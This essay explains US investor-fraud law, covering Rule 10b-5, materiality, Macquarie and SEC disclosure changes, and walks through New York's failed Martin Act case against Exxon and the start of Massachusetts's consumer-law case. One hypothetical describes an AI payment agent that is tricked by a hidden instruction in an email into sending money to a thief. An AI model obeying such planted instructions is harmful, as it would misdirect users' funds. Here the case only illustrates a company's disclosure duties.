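# Investor-fraud law as a way to bring out what companies know about the risks they create

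## What must a company tell investors about risks it knows of?

Securities law governs how companies raise money from investors. In the United States it rests mainly on two statutes that Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new shares to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers trading afterwards, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces both. The states also have their own statutes. The federal rules mostly require truthful information and leave investors to decide whether an investment is any good.

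Since about 2015, prosecutors, shareholders and former employees have tried to use investor-fraud laws to find out what companies know about the harm they may cause. New York's attorney general sued the oil company Exxon over its statements about the cost of climate change, and lost in 2019. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, took the company's internal research to the SEC in 2021. People now make similar arguments about companies that develop advanced AI. Few laws require a company to publish its research on the dangers it poses to outsiders. But a company that sells shares may not lie to the buyers, and if it is suspected of lying, an agency or a court has a reason to demand the research. How much these laws can reveal depends on what a company owes its investors.

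### Two separate duties

A security is a share, a bond or a similar investment that the law regulates. Convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and stock options generally count too. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946) that the term also covers any arrangement in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. An investment need not trade on an exchange to be a security, so a start-up that sells shares to ten venture capital funds is selling securities.

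A company must file regular public reports if its securities are listed on an exchange, its shares are widely held, or it has completed a registered public offering, according to the SEC's 2026 proposal to change the reporting rules, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*. A private company that meets none of these conditions does not have to file them. The reports are an annual Form 10-K and quarterly Form 10-Qs, and most of their contents outside the financial statements follow a list of requirements called Regulation S-K.

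The duty not to deceive applies to far more people. Its main federal source is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote in 1942. The government's online text of the rule, the eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, prohibits fraud by "any person". The rule covers fraud "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security" (FindLaw, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). Theranos, a blood-testing company, never listed its shares, but the SEC still charged it with fraud in 2018 over what it had told private investors.

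### What an investor has to prove

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must establish six things, which the Supreme Court listed in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005).

1. A material misrepresentation or omission. The defendant said something false, or left out a fact and so made its own words misleading, and the fact was important enough to count.
2. Scienter, which means intent to deceive. Federal appeals courts also accept serious recklessness, but carelessness is not enough. Since 1995 the complaint itself has had to contain facts that support a strong inference of this state of mind, and the investor normally has to write it without having seen the company's documents.
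3. A connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The false words need not appear in a document for investors. In 1964 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur put out a press release that played down rumours of a large ore find, and a federal appeals court held in 1968 that a release of a kind investors would rely on was connection enough. But only people who bought or sold the security can sue. Someone whom the company's product injures, and who never traded its shares, has no claim.
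4. Reliance. The investor traded because of the deception. Buyers of shares on an efficient exchange can usually skip the proof, because courts presume that the market price reflects what the company has said publicly. Buyers of shares in a private company generally have to show what they heard or read.
5. Economic loss.
6. Loss causation. The deception, and not a falling market or some unrelated bad news, brought about the loss. Investors usually point to a drop in the price on the day the truth came out.

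Unlike private investors, the SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss. When the fraud is in the sale of securities, it can bring a case under a section of the 1933 Act that sometimes requires only negligence. Some state laws require even less. New York's Martin Act, for example, lets the state attorney general win without proving intent.

### What counts as material

The definition of materiality comes from a dispute over a shareholder vote. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), Justice Thurgood Marshall treated an omitted fact as material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's vote. Put another way, knowing the fact would have to make a significant difference to the "total mix" of information that shareholders had. The lower court had asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. Marshall rejected that standard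 as too low because companies afraid of lawsuits would then bury their shareholders in trivia. SEC chairman Paul Atkins raised the same concern in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), citing Marshall's opinion when he complained that companies' reports mix material information with a mass of plainly immaterial information.

The Court applied the same test to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was holding them. The company argued that the talks could not matter to investors until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and told courts to consider both how likely an uncertain event was and how large its effect on the company would be.

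The Supreme Court rejected another bright-line rule in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case closer to the problem of hidden hazards. Matrixx made about 70 percent of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy, and had received reports from doctors of patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. The company argued that a handful of reports could not be material without statistical significance. The Court unanimously disagreed, because a reasonable investor might still care about such evidence. An early or inconclusive internal finding can therefore be material.

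The test is how important a risk is to investors. A hazard that could reduce sales or lead to lawsuits or regulatory action will usually meet it. A hazard that would harm only people outside the company, at no cost to the company, may not, however serious it is.

### Silence and half-truth

A company may be free to withhold a fact even if it is material. The Supreme Court said in *Basic* that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless the company has a duty to disclose, and American law imposes no general duty to disclose material facts. Companies must answer set questions at set intervals. Between those reports, they may keep trade secrets, negotiations and unfinished investigations private. A rule requiring immediate disclosure of every material fact would leave them little room to do this.

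In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company commits fraud when it has a duty to disclose something and says nothing. A Macquarie subsidiary ran terminals that stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a cap of 0.5 percent on the sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that an SEC rule had required Macquarie to report the threat and that the failure to do so was itself fraud. An appeals court in New York agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

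The Supreme Court's reasoning started from the wording of Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids leaving out facts that are necessary to make "the statements made" not misleading. An investor must therefore first identify a statement. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quotes the opinion's definition of a pure omission, which occurs when a speaker says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. In an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the opinion, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing about it, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

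The justices also pointed to Section 11 of the 1933 Act, which covers the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public. Section 11 expressly penalises leaving out a fact that the law required the company to include. Congress therefore knew how to punish silence, but Section 10(b), the source of Rule 10b-5, has no such language. Moab objected that companies would now enjoy "broad immunity" whenever they fraudulently left out something that the SEC required. The Court answered that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the SEC can still enforce its own rules. That seems right as a reading of the text, but it means that punishing plain silence in periodic reports is largely up to the SEC and depends on the priorities of whoever runs it.

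Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* notes that the Court gave no guidance on what counts as a "statement made" or on when a half-truth misleads. The Court also left open whether the other two parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions.

### One test result, three statements

Suppose a private firm called Northmere sells an AI agent that pays its customers' bills. In March, its engineers run 200 trials in which an email to the agent contains a hidden instruction from a thief. The agent sends the thief money in 31 of them. The engineers tell the chief executive in writing that a fix will take nine months. The agent brings in four-fifths of Northmere's revenue, so the result is material by any standard. In April, Northmere sells new shares to a group of investors.

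If a company says nothing about the security of its agent, a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) fails because the omission doesn't make any statement misleading. But companies seldom sell shares without making statements about the business. Investors ask questions, and the purchase contract normally contains factual assurances, any of which could turn the silence into a half-truth. Some federal appeals courts have also held that a company trading in its own shares must, like any other insider, either disclose what it knows or refrain from trading. After *Macquarie*, an investor would probably have to make that argument under the parts of the rule that the Supreme Court left open.

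Suppose Northmere tells investors, "Security is at the heart of everything we build." Judges usually dismiss claims over such statements as puffery, meaning talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A slightly more specific statement carries more legal risk. "We test our agent extensively against attack before every release" may be literally true, but an investor could fairly argue that it is a half-truth because it mentions testing but leaves out the results. "We believe our agent is secure" falls somewhere between the two. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case under Section 11, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that conflict with its apparent basis, and lower courts have since applied that reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

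Finally, suppose the chief executive tells investors, "Our tests have found no way to make the agent misdirect a payment." That is a false statement of fact, and the engineers' message is strong evidence of scienter. It would be weaker evidence if it had gone no higher than a middle manager, because many courts ask whether the person who made or approved the statement knew it was false. Even with strong evidence of scienter, investors would recover nothing unless the shares lost value and they could show that the lie caused the loss.

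The law therefore gives Northmere a reason to say as little as possible about its tests. The Court acknowledged in *Matrixx* that companies can control what they must disclose by controlling what they say to the market. Fraud law can draw out what a company knows only if the company has already said something fairly specific.

### The two rules that ask about risk

Two items of Regulation S-K directly cover risk for companies that file reports. Item 105 requires a company to disclose, under the heading "risk factors", the material factors that make an investment in it risky. Item 303 requires management to discuss the company's results, including "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or income. Item 303, which Macquarie allegedly violated, comes closer to internal knowledge because it covers trends that management knows of. Neither item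 requires companies to disclose test results as such.

If Northmere listed its shares, Item 303 would probably require it to warn that a security flaw could hold back revenue for most of a year, but it could do so without mentioning the 31 failures in 200 trials. Under Item 105 it might write that attackers "may" be able to manipulate its agent, and courts disagree about whether such wording is misleading when the event has already happened. If it left the matter out of its reports altogether, the SEC could act, but investors would need to point to a statement that the omission made misleading. If the omission was in a registration statement, investors who bought the newly registered shares could sue under Section 11 without proving that the company meant to deceive.

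The risk factors in company filings have become long and, for most purposes, not very informative. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, a February 2026 speech, Atkins recalled supporting the 2005 rule that extended them from prospectuses to annual and quarterly reports. He and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", but the section is now on average one of the longest in a Form 10-K. In 2020 the SEC began to require a summary when the section runs past fifteen pages, and many companies kept the long version and added a summary. Atkins suggested that one reason for the length is that cautionary language helps a company defend itself in court, because the law protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of, and readers have little way to tell which ones the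 company has already encountered in its own laboratory.

### Changes at the SEC in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has been revising its disclosure rules since 2025 and is moving towards requiring less disclosure. It began in May 2025 with executive pay. In January 2026 Atkins extended the review to the rest of Regulation S-K and invited comments until 13 April. In his February speech he suggested two changes to risk factors. One was a shared list of generic risks that companies could refer to instead of writing their own. The other was a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability for failing to disclose the impact of publicised events likely to affect most companies. Neither would excuse a firm in Northmere's position, because its test result is unpublished and specific to its product.

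The SEC's May 2026 proposal would matter more. It would reserve the full disclosure requirements for companies whose publicly held shares have been worth at least $2 billion for two years running. All other reporting companies could leave risk factors out of Forms 10-K and 10-Q, as the smallest companies already can. They would still have to provide the discussion required by Item 303, but it would cover two years instead of three. About 81 percent of reporting companies would qualify for these lighter requirements, but they account for only 6.5 percent of the total value of publicly held shares.

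The change matters more than that percentage suggests, because another clause would keep every newly reporting company in the lighter group for at least five years, whatever its size. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that listed in April 2026 would not have to include risk factors in an annual report until the one it filed in 2032. The prospectus for its original share sale would still need them, since the exemption covers only periodic reports. The SEC argues that lighter rules will draw more companies out of private markets, where investors often learn less, and notes that the number of companies reporting on domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. It concedes that some information will be lost, and asked commenters whether the very largest newcomers need five years. Many companies would probably keep writing risk factors voluntarily for the legal protection,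 but they would have more freedom to choose what to include.

None of this had become final by late November 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a law firm's survey dated 23 November, described a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K as still in progress and forecast final versions of some proposals in early 2027. The survey lists formal proposals that would change who must answer the risk questions and how often, including an option to report every six months instead of every quarter, but it mentions no proposal to rewrite Item 105 or Item 303. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) would withdraw the agency's most ambitious attempt to ask about one particular danger, a set of climate-risk requirements that an earlier commission adopted and that never took effect.

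### How internal knowledge gets out

Under these rules, what a company knows can reach outsiders in three main ways.

A company can disclose a risk it knows of in a required filing. The disclosure comes before anyone has proved wrongdoing, and anyone can read it for free. But the company's own lawyers choose the words, and the rules concern danger to the investment.

An investigation or a lawsuit can force a company to reveal what it knows about a risk. The SEC and state attorneys general can subpoena documents, often before deciding whether to sue. Private investors have to wait for discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and give sworn testimony. In federal securities fraud cases, a 1995 statute generally freezes discovery until the judge has refused to dismiss the complaint. Investors therefore have to plead fraud convincingly without the documents that would best show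 it, and many cases end at that stage. Documents that are handed over may stay confidential unless the case reaches a hearing or a trial.

An employee can also report the company to the SEC. Under a whistleblower programme that Congress set up in 2010, the SEC pays between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. An employee may have documents that an outside investor cannot get. To interest the SEC, though, the employee has to show that the company misled its investors, not just that it endangered the public.

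## Why did New York lose its fraud case against Exxon?

New York investigated Exxon's private view of a risk and then took the company to court. The attorney general's office spent more than three years collecting documents and testimony, and the statute it was enforcing does not require proof of intent. On 10 December 2019 a judge in Manhattan nevertheless ruled for Exxon on every remaining claim.

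### From climate science to carbon prices

In 2015 Inside Climate News and the Los Angeles Times published investigations into Exxon's early research on global warming, which its scientists had begun in the 1970s. The articles led many people to accuse the company of misleading the public about a danger it understood. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, made the same accusation in a report. *NY AG’s Lawsuit Against ExxonMobil for Climate Fraud* (Frumhoff, 2018) later summarised the group's position that Exxon's executives knew their products were a threat and spent tens of millions of dollars spreading doubt and blocking government action.

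Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, subpoenaed Exxon in November 2015. The New York Times reported on 5 November that he was investigating whether Exxon had lied to the public about climate change and to investors about what climate change might do to the oil business. Exxon sued in federal court to stop this investigation and a similar one in Massachusetts, which later led to a separate suit based partly on consumer law. Exxon argued that the attorneys general were punishing it for its opinions on climate policy, and pointed to a press conference that Schneiderman had held with former vice president Al Gore in 2016 (ExxonMobil, 2018). A federal judge dismissed Exxon's suit, and Exxon appealed.

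By August 2018 Exxon's lawyers had told a New York judge that the state should "put up or shut up", according to Insurance Journal's *New York AG ‘Puts Up,’ Sues Exxon Over Climate Change Disclosures* (2018). Barbara Underwood, who had succeeded Schneiderman, sued Exxon on 24 October.

By then the state had stopped pursuing the question of whether Exxon had misled the public. The New York Attorney General's *Complaint* (2018) accused Exxon of deceiving investors about how it managed the risk of climate *regulation*. It alleged that Exxon had understated future carbon costs in its business plans, ignored them when valuing existing assets, left them out of its forecast of demand for transport fuel, and published a misleading analysis of a scenario in which warming stays below two degrees. None of these allegations depended on what Exxon's scientists had known in 1980.

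Investor-fraud law explains much of this narrowing. The state had to show that Exxon had made a misleading statement that mattered to people who traded its shares. Old research could show what Exxon knew, but by 2014 most investors already knew that burning oil warms the planet, and Exxon had already warned in its annual reports that climate rules could reduce demand for its products. But investors could not see how Exxon was planning for those rules.

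### What the Martin Act allows

The New York legislature passed the Martin Act in 1921, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody. Private investors cannot sue under it, but it gives the attorney general unusually wide powers to investigate. The statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Investigation by attorney-general*, allows the attorney general to open an inquiry "either upon complaint or otherwise". The attorney general can subpoena documents and question witnesses before filing a lawsuit, whereas private investors normally have to wait for discovery.

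The inquiry is also confidential. A witness who reveals what he learned in it without the attorney general's permission commits a misdemeanour (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 352*). The attorney general may sue once he believes "from evidence satisfactory to him" that someone has committed fraud (New York State Senate, *Action by attorney-general*). Much of what investigators find may therefore stay private unless the attorney general publishes it or goes to trial.

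To win a case under the Martin Act, the state does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, that any investor relied on what it said, or that any investor lost money. The act covers "concealment" and "suppression" as well as false statements. A companion statute, Executive Law section 63(12), which applies to repeated or persistent fraud, does not require intent or reliance either.

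The state still has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the company made a false or misleading statement or left something out, and that the misstatement or omission was material. New York's courts use the federal definition of materiality, the "total mix" test from *TSC Industries*. New York failed to prove materiality, and the judge also found that Exxon had not misled anyone.

### Two carbon prices

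In 2013 some Exxon shareholders asked the company how it would cope if governments restricted fossil fuels. Two of them withdrew proposals for a shareholder vote after Exxon agreed to publish its answers. On 31 March 2014 it released two reports, *Energy and Carbon – Managing the Risks* and *Energy and Climate*. Exxon wrote that it was confident none of its oil and gas reserves would become "stranded", meaning too costly to develop or operate.

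The reports described a "proxy cost of carbon", a single price for each ton of carbon dioxide. It represented all the policies governments might adopt, since nobody could predict whether they would tax emissions, cap them, or require more efficient cars. Exxon had used the idea since about 2007 in its annual forecast, the *Outlook for Energy*. It had a separate figure, the greenhouse gas (GHG) cost, in an internal planning manual called the DataGuide, which went to about 150 business units. *Managing the Risks* mentioned GHG costs but gave no amounts for them.

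| | Proxy cost of carbon | GHG cost |
|---|---|---|
| What it represented | The combined effect of all climate policies on energy use | Direct charges on the emissions of a particular project |
| Where Exxon used it | Forecasts of demand, which fed into oil and gas prices and so into expected revenue | Project budgets, as an operating expense |
| Developed countries | About $60 a ton in 2030 and $80 in 2040 | Up to $40 a ton in the manual before June 2014; less than $5 in a model of an Alberta project |
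| Other countries | Often $20 to $40 a ton in 2040 | Nothing in the manual's base calculations |
| Published amounts | Yes, for 2030 and 2040 | No, until the trial |

The difference matters most for projects that pollute heavily. Suppose an oil field will emit a million tons of carbon dioxide in 2040. If Exxon enters $80 a ton as an expense, the field's projected costs for that year rise by $80 million, compared with $5 million at $5 a ton. If the $80 appears only in the demand forecast, it slightly lowers the expected price of oil for every field, including those with very low emissions. An investor judging whether Exxon's dirtiest projects could survive strict climate rules would want to know which calculation the company used.

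In a post-trial brief, the New York Attorney General (2019) argued that Exxon had told investors it was entering the $80 as an expense. The brief cited *Managing the Risks*, where Exxon wrote that it required all significant proposed projects to include "a cost of carbon", and *Energy and Climate*, which used the hybrid phrase "GHG proxy cost". It also cited the 2016 shareholder meeting, where the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, described the proxy price and said, "So we choose to put it in as a cost."

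Exxon replied that it had always used two measures for different purposes. It had told investors that business units must include GHG costs "where appropriate", and it had never promised that those costs would equal the proxy cost.

### What happened in Alberta

The state's best documents concerned the oil sands of Alberta, Canada, where extracting heavy oil emits unusually large amounts of greenhouse gas. In June 2014 Exxon raised the manual's GHG cost for developed countries to match the proxy cost from 2030 onwards. When planners applied the new figures to the Alberta projects, they wrote in internal messages of "massive GHG costs" and warned of "large write-downs" of reserves.

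Exxon chose what an employee called an "alternate methodology", which assumed that the projects would pay only the emissions charge Alberta's law already required and that this charge would stay flat for decades. In a 2015 model of one project, Kearl, planners applied $24.30 a ton to 20 percent of the emissions through 2065, an average of $4.86 for each ton emitted. According to the state, using the published figures would have added more than $11.5 billion to that project's costs. That total is not discounted, even though Exxon would not have had to pay most of it for decades.

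In its complaint, the state alleged that Exxon had left out more than $25 billion of projected costs across fourteen oil sands projects. It also alleged that at another site, Cold Lake, Exxon's own planners had calculated that the published prices would shorten the field's life by 28 years and remove more than 300 million barrels from the company's internal reserves estimate.

Exxon said that local knowledge was better than a default figure. Tillerson testified that Alberta's government did not want to put the oil sands out of business, because it needed the jobs and the tax revenue. The manual told planners to use more precise local information when they had it, and Alberta's law was more precise than a worldwide assumption. That is a good reason to use the legal charge for 2015 or 2017, but a much weaker reason to assume the same charge in 2045, especially for a company that was telling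 investors to expect stricter policies.

### The trial

Justice Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury in the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. The trial ran from 22 October to 7 November 2019 (White & Case, 2019). In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, Ostrager (2019) counted twelve days of trial and eighteen witnesses, ten of them present or former Exxon employees. The state had called most of those ten as hostile witnesses, but Ostrager found all ten truthful.

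At closing arguments the state dropped two of its four claims, for common-law fraud and equitable fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York’s Climate-Change Accounting Case* called these the two most damning claims and reported that the state's lawyer gave no explanation. The attorney general's office later told a federal court that they had become redundant. Shortly before the state sued, New York's highest court had held that Martin Act claims expired after three years, which would have put claims over the 2014 reports in doubt. The common-law claims had a longer limit. The legislature extended the Martin Act's limit in 2019, so the extra claims no longer offered the state anything it could not get under the statutes.

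That is a plausible account, but giving up a claim of intentional fraud on the last day of trial still looked like a retreat. Ostrager thought the state would have lost the dropped claims anyway, since it could not win even the claims that did not require proof of intent or reliance.

The state had told the court that it would call investors whom Exxon had misled. Three of its witnesses came from the investment world, but in Ostrager's view, it called no investors who had been misled.

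- Natasha Lamb worked for Arjuna Capital, whose shareholder proposal had led to *Managing the Risks*. She testified that it would have been "very material" to know that Exxon used the $80 only to forecast demand. But she did not invest in Exxon or recommend its shares, and she had written that the company's "day of reckoning" was approaching. Ostrager found her "manifestly biased".
- Michael Garland worked for the New York City comptroller, whose office managed about $1 billion of Exxon stock for city pension funds. He testified that Exxon's use of a carbon price had been a "source of comfort". But he had not read the 2014 reports when they came out, and he made no investment decisions. Ostrager wrote that it was unclear why the state had called him.
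- Roger Read, an analyst at the bank Wells Fargo, testified by video. He said he had "definitely" understood that Exxon applied the published price to its own costs. But he had read the reports about a year late, had learned nothing new from them that he could recall, and had not changed his view of the company.

Read's evidence was the most useful to both sides. If the state was right about Exxon's practice, Read had misunderstood it and published his misunderstanding in a report praising Exxon for being "ahead of the curve" on climate risk. Ostrager accepted in a footnote that Read had apparently believed the proxy cost was an expense, but concluded that this belief should not have affected Read's overall analysis of the stock.

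### The dispute over the share price

The Martin Act did not require the state to prove that shareholders had lost money, but the state wanted Exxon to compensate them, so it had to estimate their losses. It also hoped to use share-price movements to show that the deception was material. Its expert, Eli Bartov, did an event study, which measures how a share price moves when news comes out and tests whether the movement is too large to be chance. He reasoned that Exxon's statements had inflated the price and that it had fallen as the truth emerged.

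Bartov identified three falls in Exxon's share price. The shares fell 2.14 percent after a Los Angeles Times report on 20 January 2016 that California's attorney general was investigating Exxon, 1.72 percent that September on news of an SEC investigation, and 1.43 percent in June 2017 when New York set out its allegations in a court filing. Only the first fall was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, although the third came very close. A second expert, Peter Boukouzis, combined these falls with the quarterly holdings of large investors and estimated a total loss of $476 million to $1.6 billion. Ostrager gave the lower figure as $460 million.

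Ostrager rejected both estimates. The share price had not risen when Exxon published the reports, and none of the three news items revealed that any statement by Exxon was false. A company's shares may fall on news of an investigation even if the company did nothing wrong. Exxon's expert, Allen Ferrell of Harvard Law School, added that the price had not moved significantly when the New York Times reported Schneiderman's inquiry in November 2015, or when the SEC later dropped its own investigation.

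Some of these criticisms are weaker than they sound. As the New York Attorney General pointed out, a false statement that repeats what investors already believe can keep a share price up without raising it, and Exxon had published the same map of proxy costs in its 2013 *Outlook*. Some courts have also accepted news of an investigation as partial disclosure of a fraud. But these points do not tie the state's case to the only price fall that clearly passed the statistical test, which followed the January 2016 article. Ferrell testified that the article was "about the science of climate change". The state had chosen not to litigate that broader question, and its theory concerned the difference between two internal price assumptions.

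Boukouzis had also replaced the GHG costs in 27 of Exxon's internal models with the proxy cost. He conceded that Exxon did not use at least 19 of them for investment decisions, and that he did not know whether senior management had seen any of them. An employee of Imperial Oil, Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, showed that Boukouzis had misread some of the models and had doubled or tripled some results. Even after Boukouzis's changes, the projects had an average rate of return of 12.7 percent. Ostrager gave Boukouzis's evidence no weight.

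### Why the judge found nothing material

The state would have lost on materiality even if Ostrager had agreed that the reports were misleading. He wrote that no reasonable investor between 2013 and 2016 would have made decisions based on speculative costs, two or three decades away, for projects that Exxon had not identified. Exxon had told investors that it kept the economic basis of its investment decisions secret for competitive reasons. Ostrager read the reports as general descriptions that nobody could have used in a valuation. Exxon's expert Marc Zenner found that analysts' reports almost never mentioned either measure.

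Ostrager also gave weight to Exxon's audited accounts and its filings with the SEC. The state did not claim that anything in Exxon's annual Form 10-K was false, and the SEC had ended its own investigation without requiring any correction. The state did argue that Exxon should have reduced the book value of one gas facility, at Mobile Bay on the Gulf coast, by $320 million to $478 million in 2015. Exxon's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, disagreed, and Ostrager sided with the auditor. He added that even the state's figure was less than 1 percent of Exxon's market value.

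Near the start of the decision, the judge wrote that he did not intend to excuse Exxon's responsibility for global warming, but that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case."

### Was it the facts, the theory or the numbers?

The state had a stronger argument that Exxon misled investors than the decision suggests. Its best evidence was an internal presentation from May 2014 for the committee of Exxon's top executives. A note in the presentation recommended raising the GHG cost, partly because Exxon had "implied" in the two reports that it used the published figures "when evaluating investments". The decision does not quote this note. Ostrager accepted Exxon employees' testimony that they raised the cost because they expected governments to adopt a uniform carbon price by 2030, and that they had been discussing the change for at least four years. That may well explain the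 change, but not why someone at Exxon wrote that the reports had given investors the wrong impression.

Other evidence also suggested that Exxon's disclosures could confuse investors. A senior director at PricewaterhouseCoopers who had worked on Exxon's audits for years testified that he had used the terms "proxy cost" and "GHG cost" interchangeably. If the auditor could not tell them apart, an ordinary shareholder was unlikely to. Ostrager conceded that the crucial sentence containing "where appropriate" could perhaps have been in bold type.

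On materiality, the state argued that the truth only had to carry real weight in an investor's decision, not necessarily change it. It pointed out that 72 institutions with nearly $3 trillion in assets had written to Exxon to ask about this risk, and that Exxon had answered with two reports that its chief executive edited and approved. Exxon's head of investor relations had written in a June 2014 email that "real investors" cared about them. The state's brief called it "absurd" for Exxon to claim later that nobody cared about them.

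This does prove that investors cared about the subject, but the state also had to show that they would have cared about the gap between the two figures, and its numbers were weak evidence of that. Costs in the distant future have little effect on what a project is worth today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a charge of $80 in 2040 is worth about $7 in 2015. The $11.5 billion for Kearl was an undiscounted total over about fifty years, and the projects in Boukouzis's sample stayed profitable after he added the higher costs. The state never produced an investor or analyst who said that the correct figures would have led to a different valuation or vote, so it had to rely on the share price, where its evidence was poor.

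One part of Ostrager's reasoning is harder to defend. He wrote that because Exxon's models were secret, departures in them from its stated assumptions "could not have altered the total mix" of information available to the public. But under *TSC Industries*, a court must consider what would have happened if the company had disclosed the missing fact. Read literally, his sentence would protect any company that misdescribes a practice its investors cannot observe, which is when they most need the law's help. He had several other grounds for his decision, so the error, if it was one, probably did not change the result.

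New York's difficulties probably had more to do with its evidence of materiality than with its choice of theory, although a theory about assumptions for 2040 made that evidence much harder to find. A claim about Exxon's early climate research would have been closer to what angered the public, but the state would still have had to identify a recent statement that misled investors and show that the truth would have mattered to them. Private investors in Texas chose a claim much closer to New York's. In 2018 a federal judge let their suit go ahead, reasoning that an investor would probably find the alleged gap between the two costs significant.

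Politics may also have hurt the state's case. Ostrager referred to Schneiderman's "politically motivated statements" and called the lawsuit "ill-conceived". When an attorney general announces a climate campaign and then sues over project budgets, a judge may question the motive for the suit. It is hard to say how much this affected the result, since Ostrager based his main findings on the testimony.

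### What became public

Through subpoenas and discovery, the state obtained millions of pages from Exxon and questioned dozens of witnesses. The public saw a small part of this material. Ostrager noted that the state had published scores of confidential models and memoranda at trial, many about projects Exxon had not pursued and might never pursue. Outsiders learned for the first time what GHG costs the DataGuide contained, and could read the messages about write-downs in Alberta and the notes from the May 2014 presentation. The state also introduced a memorandum in which Tom Eizember, a planning manager, wrote that the oil prices Tillerson chose for planning had more to do with the "signal" he wanted to send than with what the market would do.

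Attorney General Letitia James said after the ruling that Exxon had been made to answer publicly for its internal decisions for the first time. In *N.Y. loses ‘round one,’ but fight against Big Oil isn’t over*, Hijazi (2019) described the result as the state's failure to present enough evidence. The state did not appeal by its deadline of 10 January 2020. Three days later Anderson (2020), a lawyer for Exxon, sent the decision to the federal appeals court considering Exxon's suit against the investigators and argued that the ruling helped show the fraud investigation had been a pretext.

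The two sides fought over documents about carbon prices and project budgets. Before the case began, journalists had already made public the global warming research that prompted the subpoena.

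## Does consumer protection law reach further than investor fraud law?

Massachusetts investigated Exxon alongside New York but sued it under a consumer protection statute. Every American state has one. Many follow the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and let the state attorney general sue on the public's behalf. These laws cover companies that sell to the public, whether or not the public can buy their shares. In 2026 Florida, Texas and California used such laws against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is still a private company.

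### One statute for drivers and shareholders

Chapter 93A of the Massachusetts General Laws, which dates from 1967, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in "trade or commerce". The legislature defined that phrase to include the sale of securities as well as goods and services. The attorney general can therefore treat a misleading report to shareholders and a misleading petrol advertisement as violations of the same section. In 2019, Attorney General Maura Healey alleged both in one complaint against Exxon.

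The test for deception resembles investor law's test for materiality but is probably easier to meet. In *Aspinall v. Philip Morris* (2004), a case about "light" cigarettes, Massachusetts's highest court held that an advertisement is deceptive if it could mislead reasonable consumers into acting differently than they otherwise would.

| | Martin Act (New York) | Chapter 93A (Massachusetts) |
|---|---|---|
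| Whom the deception must concern | People who buy or sell securities | Consumers, investors or other businesses |
| What the attorney general must prove | A misleading statement or omission that a reasonable investor would consider important | A deceptive practice that could lead a reasonable person to act differently, or an unfair practice |
| What the attorney general need not prove | Intent, reliance or loss | Intent, reliance or loss, though penalties require that the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law |
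| What a court can order | An end to the practice, repayment to investors, surrender of profits; the state can also prosecute | An end to the practice, repayment of losses, up to $5,000 for each violation, the state's legal costs |

Massachusetts also treats silence more strictly than Rule 10b-5(b) does. A regulation under Chapter 93A makes it a violation to withhold from a buyer any fact that might have influenced the buyer not to go ahead with the purchase. The fact must still bear on that decision, so the rule may not cover dangers to people other than the buyer.

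### Seven years without a trial

Healey sent Exxon a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, on 19 April 2016. Exxon asked a state court to throw it out and sued Healey in federal court. In January 2017 a state judge upheld the demand, and Healey declared that Exxon "must come clean about what it knew about climate change" (Fortune 2017). Exxon appealed, arguing that Massachusetts courts had no authority over a Texas company on this subject. The state's highest court ruled against Exxon in April 2018, citing its control over advertising at the independent petrol stations that carried its brands (TheBlaze 2018). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene in January 2019, after almost three years of litigation over whether the state could make the demand.

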